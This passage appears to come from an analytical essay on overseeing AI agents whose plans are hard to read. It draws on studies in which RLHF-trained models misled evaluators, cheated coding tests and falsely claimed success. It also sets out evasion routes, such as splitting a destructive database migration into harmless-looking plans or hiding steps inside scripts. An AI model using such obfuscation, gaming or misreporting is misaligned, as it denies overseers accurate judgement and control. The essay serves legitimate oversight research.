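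Aghamolla and Smith's explanation is that some information is difficult to convey simply. Suppose a company has developed a promising technology. Its manager could give a general forecast, which everyone would understand but nobody could check. A full technical description would convince experts, but nobody else would understand it. A manager with disappointing results could also write a long technical report, but fill it with irrelevant detail. In their model, managers with very good news write complex reports that inform, those with very bad news write complex reports that obscure, and those with middling news write simple reports. All investors can see that a report is complex, but only sophisticated ones can tell whether it informs or obscures.

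Investors may therefore react to complexity in either direction. The model always has an equilibrium in which complex reports raise the share price on average. In another equilibrium, they lower it. The model by Asriyan and colleagues leaves out the first possibility, because the overseer in that model never learns anything extra about a plan's content from its complexity.

The data fit this account, and the U-shape is stronger in companies with many institutional investors, who are presumably better readers. But the effect is small. The Fog Index averaged about 19.5, and the average differed by only about 0.15 across the ten groups. The share price is also an imperfect guide to what managers knew when they wrote, and Aghamolla and Smith describe their analysis as exploratory. Their results still suggest that a manager who marks down every long plan will sometimes mark down the best one,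 particularly if the company has a database engineer who can use the extra detail.

### Training a model to win approval

AI developers have often trained language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This process could cause the drift that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which a model learns to produce whatever its evaluators will accept.

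Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using about 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned bonuses for correct decisions and were not told whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

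For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on predicted ratings of similar arguments and another on predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They used this as a stand-in for human approval because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests per program.

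| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct output, the models' wrong answers misled people far less, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

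An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. The models of obfuscation don't include this case, because an overseer who knew that a check was usually wrong could reverse the result. These evaluators had no way of knowing that their judgments were usually wrong, and after training, more of them approved wrong answers to the reading questions with complete confidence.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to complexity. In the reading task, the trained models invented statistics, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some of that is lying and some is good rhetoric, and neither requires the text to be hard to follow. The programming task gives better evidence that complexity mattered. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branching. Evaluators who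 couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which were similar to those the model had been rewarded for passing in training. In one example, the trained model's program failed nearly three quarters of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The earlier version of the model had written a better program for the same problem, with an error that was easy to find.

So unreadable code seems to have made people's evaluations worse by pushing them towards a weaker check. But Wen and colleagues did not vary readability separately, which would have required showing some evaluators a clear version of the same wrong program.

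### Correct answers that people cannot follow

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to mislead, but it doesn't keep the work readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

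Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably at the start of the model's training, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. They had the most trouble with problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where an overseer is most needed.

When Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, the solutions stayed as legible to people as they had been before training. The model solved many more problems than before training, but fewer than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. It may be due as much to this training method as to clear writing in general, since a model could in principle work out an answer in one form and explain it in another.

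In both experiments, readability declined under a reward that took no account of it. Wen and colleagues' reward came from two automatic tests, so nobody read the model's programs during training. Kirchner and colleagues based the reward only on the final answer. Confusing a reader therefore can't have earned the models more reward, and their output became unreadable because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

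That supports a modest version of the claim about training, that hard-to-check work appears whenever developers reward something else and neglect clarity. The stronger version, that models write more densely because overseers approve what they can't follow, is still a conjecture on this evidence. The closest test is Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the reward did come from predictions of human judgement. They describe the resulting arguments as more convincing and more coherent, which is nearly the opposite of dense. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' expectation that such training would favour confident text that is easy to skim.

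Both experiments are also two years old, and Wen and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, that are far less capable than current agents. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a manager would face today. The time limits, three minutes for a 5,000-token passage and 45 seconds for a maths problem, are realistic for a hurried reviewer, but people with an afternoon might do much better.

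### Fewer errors, but harder ones to see

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss AI agents that do safety research for people to review. They argue, from reasoning rather than experiment, that human feedback trains out the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

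Training that removes the errors reviewers catch can leave a larger share of errors that they miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They miss 24 of the 100. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain. Reviewers will miss about 14 of these 24, or 57%, compared with 24% before.

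In this example, the agent's work has improved and the number of missed errors has fallen from 24 to 14, but the review has become worse. A company that measured its reviewers on the agent's earlier output would think they catch three in four errors, when they now catch fewer than half. The number of missed errors could rise if training led the agent to take on harder jobs, or replaced obvious errors with subtle ones instead of removing them.

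Wen and colleagues' programming results give the argument some support. Their evaluators usually began by looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. But the total number of wrong programs barely changed, so the model seems to have replaced those mistakes with others.

Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a safety test. They also expect some correct work to rest on arguments that people can't evaluate at all. As evidence of current problems, they cite developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But these are cases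 of cheating and lying, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Code review when most of the code comes from AI

If AI output overwhelms reviewers, software companies should be among the first to notice. Programmers submit their work as *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the shared code. A pull request closely resembles a plan submitted for approval, except that the reviewer sees the finished work.

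*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

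| | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, a share that hardly changed. In the calculations about delegated search, an overseer who ran short of time rejected whatever went unread. This company instead merged at least roughly one in six pull requests without a colleague's review, since 85% were merged and only 68% were reviewed by a person.

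He et al. found that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it would be expected to rise if review were simply failing and letting more bad code through. In the two weeks after AI-written work was merged, the developers who submitted it were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The merge rate fell only a little, but this is weaker evidence of quality because more lenient review would also keep it high.

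These results have several possible explanations. The AI-written code may have been good enough to need less checking, the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may have saved their attention for risky changes. Defects may also have accumulated without anyone noticing. He and colleagues warn that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. A change is reversed only after somebody finds the mistake, so a flaw like the one in step 147 would not appear in these figures until the old records were gone. Still, assuming that every missing defect is a well-hidden one could explain any result, and these figures are some evidence that lighter human review did less harm than one might fear.

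He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. Reviewers therefore didn't seem to be giving up on AI-written work in particular. The AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Human review became rarer because there was much more to review, and the study doesn't show that the code had become harder to understand.

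Other studies of pull requests have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports more comments on the work of four out of five coding agents than on human work, but finds that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average, possibly because they were smaller. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Many of these changes may have been easy, which would make the light scrutiny reasonable.

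*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the rate of human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappears once the analysis gives weight to individual contributors, so it may be due more to who used AI than to how reviewers treated the result. Comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half after early 2024 for both human and AI-assisted work. Reviewers may be reading less closely, or there may be more lines that need no comment.

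These studies measure how much people review, not how well. None of them tests whether reviewers find a known flaw planted in a pull request, so they don't show whether reviewers miss flaws more often in complex AI-written work than in simple work.

### Testing whether a model complicates plans on purpose

People will obfuscate deliberately if they benefit from it, as the senders in Jin and colleagues' game did. None of the experiments on AI described here tests whether a model would do the same. Wen and colleagues avoided prompts or rewards that pushed a model to mislead, and they don't claim that their model intended to. They also found that a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did no better than chance on their model, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code. One possible reason is that their model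 didn't intend to mislead.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to fool a checker by rewarding it for wrong solutions that looked right. Over training, its solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to being mostly sound with a single subtle flaw, such as a sentence of the problem turned into the wrong equation. It did not learn to hide its errors in complexity. Human judges also seemed to find the later solutions harder to evaluate, although this result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed. A model trying to deceive may therefore produce a clear plan with one bad step rather than a long, complicated one, at least when a confusing plan would make the checker suspicious.

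A direct test could use the migration plan. An agent would get a task with a sound solution and a flawed one, and a higher reward for getting the flawed one approved. It would have to describe every step truthfully, so complexity would be the only way to hide the flaw. The instructions would not mention persuasion or deception. The experimenters would randomly tell the agent that its overseer usually approves hard-to-follow plans, that its overseer always refuses them, or that nobody will review the plan.

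To measure added complexity, the experimenters could ask the agent to also write instructions for the engineer who will carry out the plan. A complicated task will make both documents complicated, and a dense style picked up in training should show in both as well. Only a difference between them would suggest that the agent wrote the plan differently because someone was going to judge it.

If an agent obfuscates deliberately, the version of a plan it submits for approval should be harder to follow than the version it writes for the engineer, mainly when the plan is flawed and the agent has been told that the overseer approves plans that are hard to follow. The gap should shrink or vanish if the agent is told that the overseer refuses such plans. An agent that writes at length to be thorough might also write more for an overseer than for an engineer, but it would have no reason to widen that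 difference when the plan is flawed. A mention of the overseer's limits in the agent's written reasoning could provide further evidence, though the absence of such a mention would prove little.

The experiment would also need human overseers, to test whether the added complexity makes them more likely to approve a flawed plan. Some would read the plan as the agent submitted it, and others would read a plain rewrite that keeps every step. If 50% approved the plain version and 60% approved the complex one, the experimenters would need about 390 readings of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This half of the experiment would be worth running even if no agent ever obfuscated on purpose, because it would isolate the effect of complexity on approval, which Wen and colleagues could not do.

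A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. The agent might not have been inclined to obfuscate, or it might have been unable to work out what would confuse this overseer. It might also have recognised that it was being tested.

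## Requiring proposers to submit simple plans

A company that worries about unreadable plans can impose a *simplicity requirement*, a rule that limits the form or complexity of the plans a proposer may submit. If the rule works, it lowers the evaluation noise and stops the proposer from raising it again. Whether it works depends heavily on what it measures.

### What the rule can measure

Length is the easiest thing to limit, because a program can count pages and return any plan over ten before the manager sees it. But the agent can shorten a ninety-page plan to ten by cutting the explanations and keeping the steps, or by writing in abbreviations and bare commands. It can also move the details into configuration files that the plan refers to. Counting those files towards the limit would stop this, but it might also rule out the checks and fallback steps that make a careful plan long.

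A limit on the number of steps, or on the dependencies between them, more directly restricts what makes a plan hard to follow. In the migration plan, for example, the deletion in step 147 depends on an earlier step because it is safe only once the new copies have been checked. But if the company allows at most 30 steps, each depending on no more than two others, the agent can still put fifty commands into a single step called "run the migration script".

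The AI can also split the migration into twenty short plans and submit them over several weeks. One plan might shorten the time for which the company keeps backups, and a later one might delete the old database. Either would be harmless alone, but together they could permanently destroy the records. Twenty plans contain 190 pairs that might interact, and a manager who reviews plans one at a time checks none of these pairs. To prevent this, the company would have to count a plan's dependencies on previously approved plans when judging whether it is simple enough.

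Another option is to permit only certain kinds of plans, such as those limited to actions on an approved list or actions that an engineer can undo. Software can check whether a plan complies, however the agent words it. The restriction is weak if a permitted action can contain other actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to run scripts can do nearly anything. Similarly, a bank whose credit formula may use only five variables could make one of them a "risk index" that a large model calculates. A narrower class of plans closes such gaps but excludes more good plans.

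Complexity here means difficulty for a particular overseer, so the most direct measure is the time a similar reader needs to predict what the plan will do. The company gives the plan to someone with the manager's background and asks, for instance, which copies of the customer records will exist after step 150. This takes a lot of work, because somebody has to read every plan and somebody else has to know the right answers. An agent that can guess the questions can explain those matters clearly and obscure the rest. The company has to score accuracy as well as speed, or a plan that readers quickly misunderstand will pass as simple.

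### The plain-English rule

Since October 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied a rule of this kind to companies' prospectuses, the documents that describe an investment to potential buyers. Companies must write the cover page, summary and risk factors in plain English. The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) describes the rule's aim as a better-informed market. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning The Plain English Rule* lists six principles, including short sentences, the active voice, everyday language and no legal jargon.

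*Plain English*, by former SEC officials Smith and Wallace, describes the goal as a document that is "understandable on the first reading". A writer can follow all of the principles without reaching that goal. For example, "Retire legacy storage" is short, active and free of legal jargon, and an agent could write all 212 steps in the same style. The SEC did anticipate that companies might move complexity into glossaries and defined terms. A related rule, which FindLaw reproduces, warns against relying on them frequently.

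*Regulation and financial disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) analysed prospectuses and annual reports from 1994 to 2009 and found that the 1998 rule substantially changed how managers wrote. The rule did not cover annual reports, although the SEC encouraged plain English in all filings. Companies still became more likely after 1998 to improve the style of their annual reports before issuing shares, presumably because they expected clearer writing to help them raise money. Companies with better governance were also more likely to comply, which is less encouraging because a simplicity requirement matters most for proposers with something to hide, and they may be the least willing to follow it.

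*Regulating Substance Through Form* (McClane, 2018) measured the style of 2,255 prospectuses and related documents for companies' first share offerings, and found that the SEC's rules increased the use of plain English but that the effect faded over time. Some of the SEC's attempts had no effect or made the writing worse in the section they targeted. McClane notes that such rules are hard to enforce, since style is partly subjective and harsh penalties are difficult to impose. A company could more easily enforce a rule on its own AI agent, because software can refuse every plan that breaks the rule.

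Prospectuses also kept growing. According to McClane, the average prospectus for a new share issue went from just under 43,000 words in 2000 to over 115,000 in 2015. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and fuller of standard phrases between 1996 and 2013. Much of the growth may not have been evasion, since new laws added disclosure duties in the same period. But a rule about how sentences are written does not limit the length of a document.

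Some evidence suggests that clearer writing helped investors. In McClane's data, companies that followed the plain-English rules poorly tended to sell their shares further below what the market would have paid, which often suggests that investors are uncertain about a company. But companies that are hard to value may also be hard to describe, and the apparent benefit of a good overall plain-English score was not statistically significant. Following the rules did not significantly increase legal fees or delay the offering, so even a small benefit could make them worthwhile.

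Researchers have also struggled to measure readability. The Fog Index, which Aghamolla and Smith used to study quarterly results, counts words of several syllables as complex. Loughran and McDonald explain in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that most such words in annual reports are ordinary ones like "company" and "management". A company could therefore improve its score by replacing "company" with "firm". In the journal article of the same title (2014), they propose the report's file size as a better indicator. That may work for researchers studying reports that companies wrote for other purposes, but companies could meet a regulator's limit on file size by moving text to another document.

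### Whether a limit on form makes a proposer more informative

The plain-English rule limits the form of a message whose author wants something from the reader. UK AISI's research agenda lists as an open problem whether such a limit could make a misaligned AI reveal more. The question builds on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which a sender designs the evidence a receiver will see.

A small calculation suggests that the answer depends on which message forms the rule still allows. The strict manager again has a prior of 0.4 and an acceptance bar of 0.5, and stands to gain or lose a million dollars. The proposer must choose the form of its message before it knows whether the plan is good, and it wants approval either way.

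- If the proposer can use any form, it can choose the uneven noise that Malenko describes, which wins approval for 40 good plans and 40 bad ones in every 100. The manager gains nothing on balance.
- If the rule requires a form that misleads equally often in both directions, the proposer's best choice is a noise of 0.4. The manager then approves 24 good plans and 24 bad ones, and still gains nothing.
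- If the rule allows only two forms, one perfectly clear and one unreadable, the proposer chooses clarity, because this manager refuses unreadable plans. The manager approves the 40 good plans and gains $40 million.

A limit on form can therefore make a proposer fully informative, or it can reduce approvals without helping the overseer. In the middle case, the proposer can still adjust its message until the overseer is only just willing to approve, so the overseer gains nothing.

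The third rule also fails with a trusting manager. A manager with a prior of 0.6 would approve an unreadable plan, so the proposer would choose the unreadable form. To protect this manager, the rule has to ban that form. A rule that permits forms that only look clear would protect neither manager, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex reports.

### A simpler plan or a simpler summary

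A simplicity requirement can apply to the plan or only to its description. If the agent merges two databases instead of three, it does less, and less can go wrong. If it only writes a two-page summary of the 212-step plan, it still carries out all 212 steps. The summary seems like the better option because the company keeps the best plan and the manager has less to read.

But the manager now has to know whether the summary is faithful, meaning that it is true and includes anything that would change the manager's decision. A summary that describes 211 of the 212 steps perfectly is still unfaithful if it leaves out step 147, the only step that matters. The manager can check the summary against the full plan, but that means reading the ninety pages. A random check of 20 steps would include step 147 only about 9% of the time.

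Short documents aren't always clear, either. American mutual funds publish summary prospectuses, which briefly describe each fund's strategies and risks. Tucker and Xia (2023), in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, examined every one filed between 2010 and 2020 and found that they often failed the plain-English standard.

A summary is more useful if the company can enforce it. If the agent states in its summary that it will delete nothing until an engineer has confirmed the new copies, the company can set the agent's permissions so that any earlier deletion fails. The manager then doesn't need to trust the summary on this point. This restriction is simple to describe, and the rest of the plan can be as complex as the agent likes.

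### When simple rules cost too much

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these two approaches in a formal model. The agent builds a function for making predictions, such as a bank's formula for scoring loan applicants. The principal, such as a financial regulator, wants somewhat different scores. The function may be too complex for the regulator to understand, so the regulator sees only an *explanation*, a simple formula that uses a few chosen variables to fit the function's predictions as closely as possible. For example, an explanation might show how average scores differ between applicants who have defaulted before and those who haven't. Many different functions have the same explanation.

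The regulator sets the rules, and then the bank builds the function it likes best among those allowed. The regulator can require a function so simple that the explanation describes it completely, which gives the regulator full control over it. Alternatively, it can allow any function whose explanation contains the values the regulator specifies. Blattner and colleagues prove that, under this second rule, the bank follows the regulator's instructions in the part the explanation covers and chooses the rest to suit itself.

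An example with invented numbers shows how the two rules compare. The bank wants accurate scores, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between a minority group and the majority. Applicants with a home-equity credit line, a loan secured on their house, belong mostly to the majority. The regulator would therefore like scores to be 10 points lower than the bank's for applicants with a credit line and 10 points higher for those without. The four kinds of applicant are equally common:

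| Applicant | Bank's preferred score | Regulator's preferred score | Simple rule using past default only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| No past default, credit line | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Past default, no credit line | 18 | 28 | 40 |
| Past default, credit line | 62 | 52 | 40 |

If the regulator does nothing, every score is 10 points from what it wants, so the average squared error is 100. The simple rule is exactly right for half of the applicants and 12 points off for the rest, so its average squared error is 72. The regulator therefore prefers imposing the simple rule to doing nothing.

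Now suppose the regulator allows complex scores but audits them. If it audits by past default, it finds nothing wrong, because the bank's scores average 80 for applicants without a past default and 40 for those with one, as the regulator wants. If it audits by credit lines instead, it finds group averages of 44 and 76 where it wants 54 and 66. The bank's best way to comply is to raise every score in the group averaging 44 by 10 points and lower every score in the group averaging 76 by 10. This produces exactly the scores the regulator prefers, and they are more accurate than the simple rule's.

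The general result has the same form. When the two sides want different predictions, allowing complexity and auditing it is better for the regulator if and only if:

average of (disagreement that the audit misses)² < average of (part of the regulator's ideal that a simple function misses)²

The left side grows with the agent's misalignment. If the bank and the regulator disagreed by only 5 points, the left side would be 25 even with the useless audit of past default, and the regulator should allow complex scores. The right side grows with the complexity of the best solution. If the regulator's ideal score depended only on past default, the right side would be zero and no audit could do better than a simple rule. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a simplicity requirement is worthwhile only when the disagreement is about as large and as complicated as the ideal solution.

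The left side also depends on what the audit covers. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best audit covers whatever best predicts the disagreement, even if that explains little of the function's overall behaviour. The audit doesn't need to be secret, because the bank in their model knows in advance what the regulator will look at.

A simplicity requirement can even create a conflict. Suppose a software company sells a hospital a tool for predicting a disease, and the two care about different groups of patients. If the tool can be as complex as necessary, both want the right prediction for every patient. But a simple tool has to be wrong about some patients, and the company will make its compromises in favour of the patients it cares about.

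Blattner and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 credit records, with 518 variables for each borrower. The complex scores could use all of these variables, while the simple ones and the audits used five. The table shows the gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants when the bank approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%:

| Credit-scoring model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
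|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.093 |
| Simple, bank's choice | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.103 |
| Complex, audit aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.103 |

With the targeted audit, the gap nearly disappeared, and predictions were more accurate than those of either simple model. In another test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in an economic downturn. Complex models with either audit again did better for the regulator than the best simple model, but targeting the audit hardly mattered: the error was 0.1555 with the targeted audit and 0.1564 with the general one. Both tests used real borrowers but imaginary regulators and banks, so they show what the rules could achieve if everyone behaved as the model assumes.

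For the migration plan, a general audit would summarize the 212 steps. Most of them are data transfers, so the summary would mostly describe transfers. A targeted audit would list every action that deletes or overwrites data and state what must have succeeded before each one. That list might have six entries, and step 147 would be one of them.

The comparison is less favourable to audits in two respects. The regulator in the model knows what it wants and where the bank's interests differ, whereas a company may not know how its agent is misaligned. If the disagreement is spread over hundreds of small details, no short list will capture it. The model also takes the explanation from the function itself, so the bank cannot falsify it. Blattner and colleagues cite research on misleading explanations, which shows that a simple account of a complex model may not reveal the behaviour that matters.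 A company would therefore need to produce the list of deletions with software that reads the agent's commands, rather than ask the agent for it.

### When a cap is worth having

Whatever a company measures, a simplicity requirement may exclude the best plan, a cost similar to the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found.

Suppose the best kind of migration plan takes 212 steps, and a good one is worth a million dollars. A cap of 30 steps rules it out. The agent can still propose merging only two of the three databases, and a good plan for that is worth v million dollars, where v is less than 1. A bad plan of either length loses a million dollars, and 70% of plans are good. The manager's evaluation noise is 0.4 for long plans and 0.1 for short ones.

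Without the cap, this manager approves everything, and the company gains 70 − 30, or $40 million per 100 plans. With the cap, the manager follows the verdict and approves 63 good plans and 3 bad ones, for a gain of $(63v − 3) million. The cap is therefore worth having if v is above about 0.68, meaning that the short plan offers more than about 68% of the best plan's value.

Changing one assumption at a time moves this threshold a long way:

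| Situation | Gain from 100 long plans | Cap pays if a good short plan is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $40 million | $0.68 million |
| Noise for long plans is 0.2 | $50 million | $0.84 million |
| A bad plan loses $4 million | Nothing, as the manager refuses them all | $0.19 million |
| 95 of every 100 plans are good | $90 million | Never pays |

The last row is consistent with Blattner and colleagues' result that requiring simplicity does more harm than good when the agent is nearly aligned. The row above it shows that a strict manager has the most to gain from a cap, because without one the company gets nothing.

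These figures assume that the cap makes plans clear. If the agent met the 30-step limit with dense wording and scripts, so that the noise for short plans was 0.3 instead of 0.1, the manager would approve 49 good plans and 9 bad ones. The gain would be 49v − 9 million, which is less than 40 million whenever v is below 1. In the original case, the company would then lose its best plan and get nothing in return. A cap that does make plans clear may also lead the agent to propose better ones. This manager approves every bad long plan but only 10% of bad short ones, so an agent seeking approval has more reason to find a good plan under the cap.

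A cap can help more when the agent searches for plans that the manager will misjudge. In the earlier example with ten drafted plans, when the agent could predict the manager's mistakes, the manager's expected value was 0.64 with an agent indifferent to the plans' value and 0.29 with a hostile one.

Now suppose a cap excludes five of the ten plans at random, and the manager judges the other five perfectly. With a threshold of 0.6, the manager can expect about 0.74 from the indifferent agent and 0.68 from the hostile one. The cap rules out the best plan half the time, but the manager still does better with either agent than without the cap.

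In practice, the excluded plans may be better than the rest. Suppose the five short plans are worth at most v instead of 1. If the manager lowers the threshold in proportion, the expected values become 0.74v and 0.68v. The cap then raises the expected value with the indifferent agent if v is above about 0.87, and with the hostile agent if v is above about 0.43. A company that suspects its agent of working against it should therefore be willing to give up more than half of a plan's potential value to be able to read it.

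## Rejecting plans the overseer cannot understand

A company can also tell the manager to reject any plan the manager can't understand, however good it looks. This rule, called *default rejection*, doesn't restrict the form of plans, so nobody has to count pages or steps, and an agent gains nothing by compressing ninety pages into ten unreadable ones. But the rule works only if the manager follows it, and the manager will sometimes have a good reason not to.

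### When refusal needs no commitment

Suppose a good plan gains the company 10, a bad one loses 90, and refusal is worth 0. The acceptance bar ω is then (0 + 90)/(10 + 90) = 0.9. A manager with a prior of 0.8 that the plan is good would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from approving a plan they can't read. The manager would therefore refuse it even without a rule against unreadable plans, and an agent that knows this has a reason to write clearly.

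With a prior of 0.95, approving the same plan is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. Refusing it gives up that 5, so a manager who has announced default rejection will want to make an exception. Managers need to commit to the rule whenever the prior is above 0.9, so commitment matters most for the agents they trust.

### Why a good record weakens the rule

The manager's trust tends to grow with each good plan. Suppose the initial estimate of 80% carries as much weight as having seen ten plans, eight of them good. After n more good plans and no bad ones, the estimate is (8 + n)/(10 + n). It reaches 90% after ten good plans and 95% after thirty, so a long run of good plans gives the manager a reason to approve the next one unread. Perez-Richet and Prady similarly suggest that complexity inflation may result if a sender's reputation strengthens the receiver's prior.

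Users of coding agents seem to check less as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users of its coding agent fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users approve a larger share this way. Their trust may be justified, since the product also improved over time.

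A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If the manager has followed the rule, all thirty good plans were readable, so they show how the agent performs when somebody can check its work. An agent that behaves well only under inspection would have the same record. A manager who keeps this in mind might still think an unreadable plan has an 80% chance of being good, and would then refuse it even without having committed to the rule.

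The company could also hide the record from the manager. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an evaluator who can't commit to an acceptance standard but decides beforehand whether to see the agent's ability. An evaluator who sees the agent's ability varies the standard too much with it, and is too strict with agents of low ability.

Ignoring an agent's track record can lose useful information, but the loss may be small. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that blind reviewers' scores for conference papers were as good at predicting later citations and publication as scores from reviewers who saw the authors' names. But academic papers are very different from AI plans. Also, a manager who doesn't know which agent wrote a plan still has a prior about AI plans in general, which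 may already be high enough for them to approve it.

### What the rule gains once proposers respond

The main argument for keeping the rule is that it changes what proposers submit. The model by Asriyan and colleagues allows a rough calculation. In the earlier numerical version, a manager with a prior of 0.7 stands to gain or lose a million dollars and approves anything with a noise above 0.3, so every proposer complicates. Suppose this manager instead commits to refusing every plan with a noise above 0.3 and following the verdict on the rest. The results for 100 plans are:

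| Situation | Good plans submitted | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70 | 64 | 16 | $48 million |
| Rule, proposers carry on as before | 70 | 32 | 3 | $29 million |
| Rule, proposers write more clearly | 70 | 40 | 3 | $37 million |
| Rule, proposers also submit only good plans | 100 | 57 | 0 | $57 million |

At first the rule costs the company nearly $20 million. Clearer writing recovers less than half of that, so the company breaks even only if the plans themselves improve, with the share of good plans rising from 70% to about 87%.

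In the model, it rises to 100%. Under the rule, a good plan is about six times as likely to pass as a bad one. The proposer in this example values an accepted bad plan only 1.7 times as much as an accepted good one. An AI agent may respond less to the rule, and may not respond at all if its developers never use the refusals in training.

The rule is also hardest to keep when it deters all bad plans, because the manager then knows that every refused plan is good. In the last row, the manager refuses 43 good plans. Approving them would gain $43 million, but if proposers came to expect this, they would again profit from submitting bad ones. A looser limit reduces the temptation to make exceptions. With a limit of 0.4, the manager accepts 68 good plans, and proposers still have no reason to submit bad ones.

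The rule helps less when most plans are already good. If a good plan pays 10, a bad one pays −90, and the prior that a plan is good is 0.95, a manager without the rule gains about 624 from 100 plans even if proposers complicate everything. A rule set at that manager's own cutoff, a noise of about 0.32, yields at most 593. A limit of 0.4 could yield up to 683, so a company that trusts its agent should set a high limit if it sets one at all.

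Some evidence from politics suggests that proposers simplify for a sceptical audience. Asriyan and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the US Congress proposes simpler policies in fields where public opinion is low, such as financial services and pharmaceuticals. But Congress then leaves federal agencies to draft additional rules, so some of the complexity may just have moved into those rules.

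### Whether a manager can hold out

*Delegated Online Search* (2022) notes that models of delegation usually assume commitment. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023) examines what happens without it. In each round, the principal announces which projects it permits. The agent, who alone knows which projects are available, either picks a permitted one or stays silent and waits for the next round.

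1. Silence suggests that the agent has no permitted project, which gives the principal a reason to permit more.
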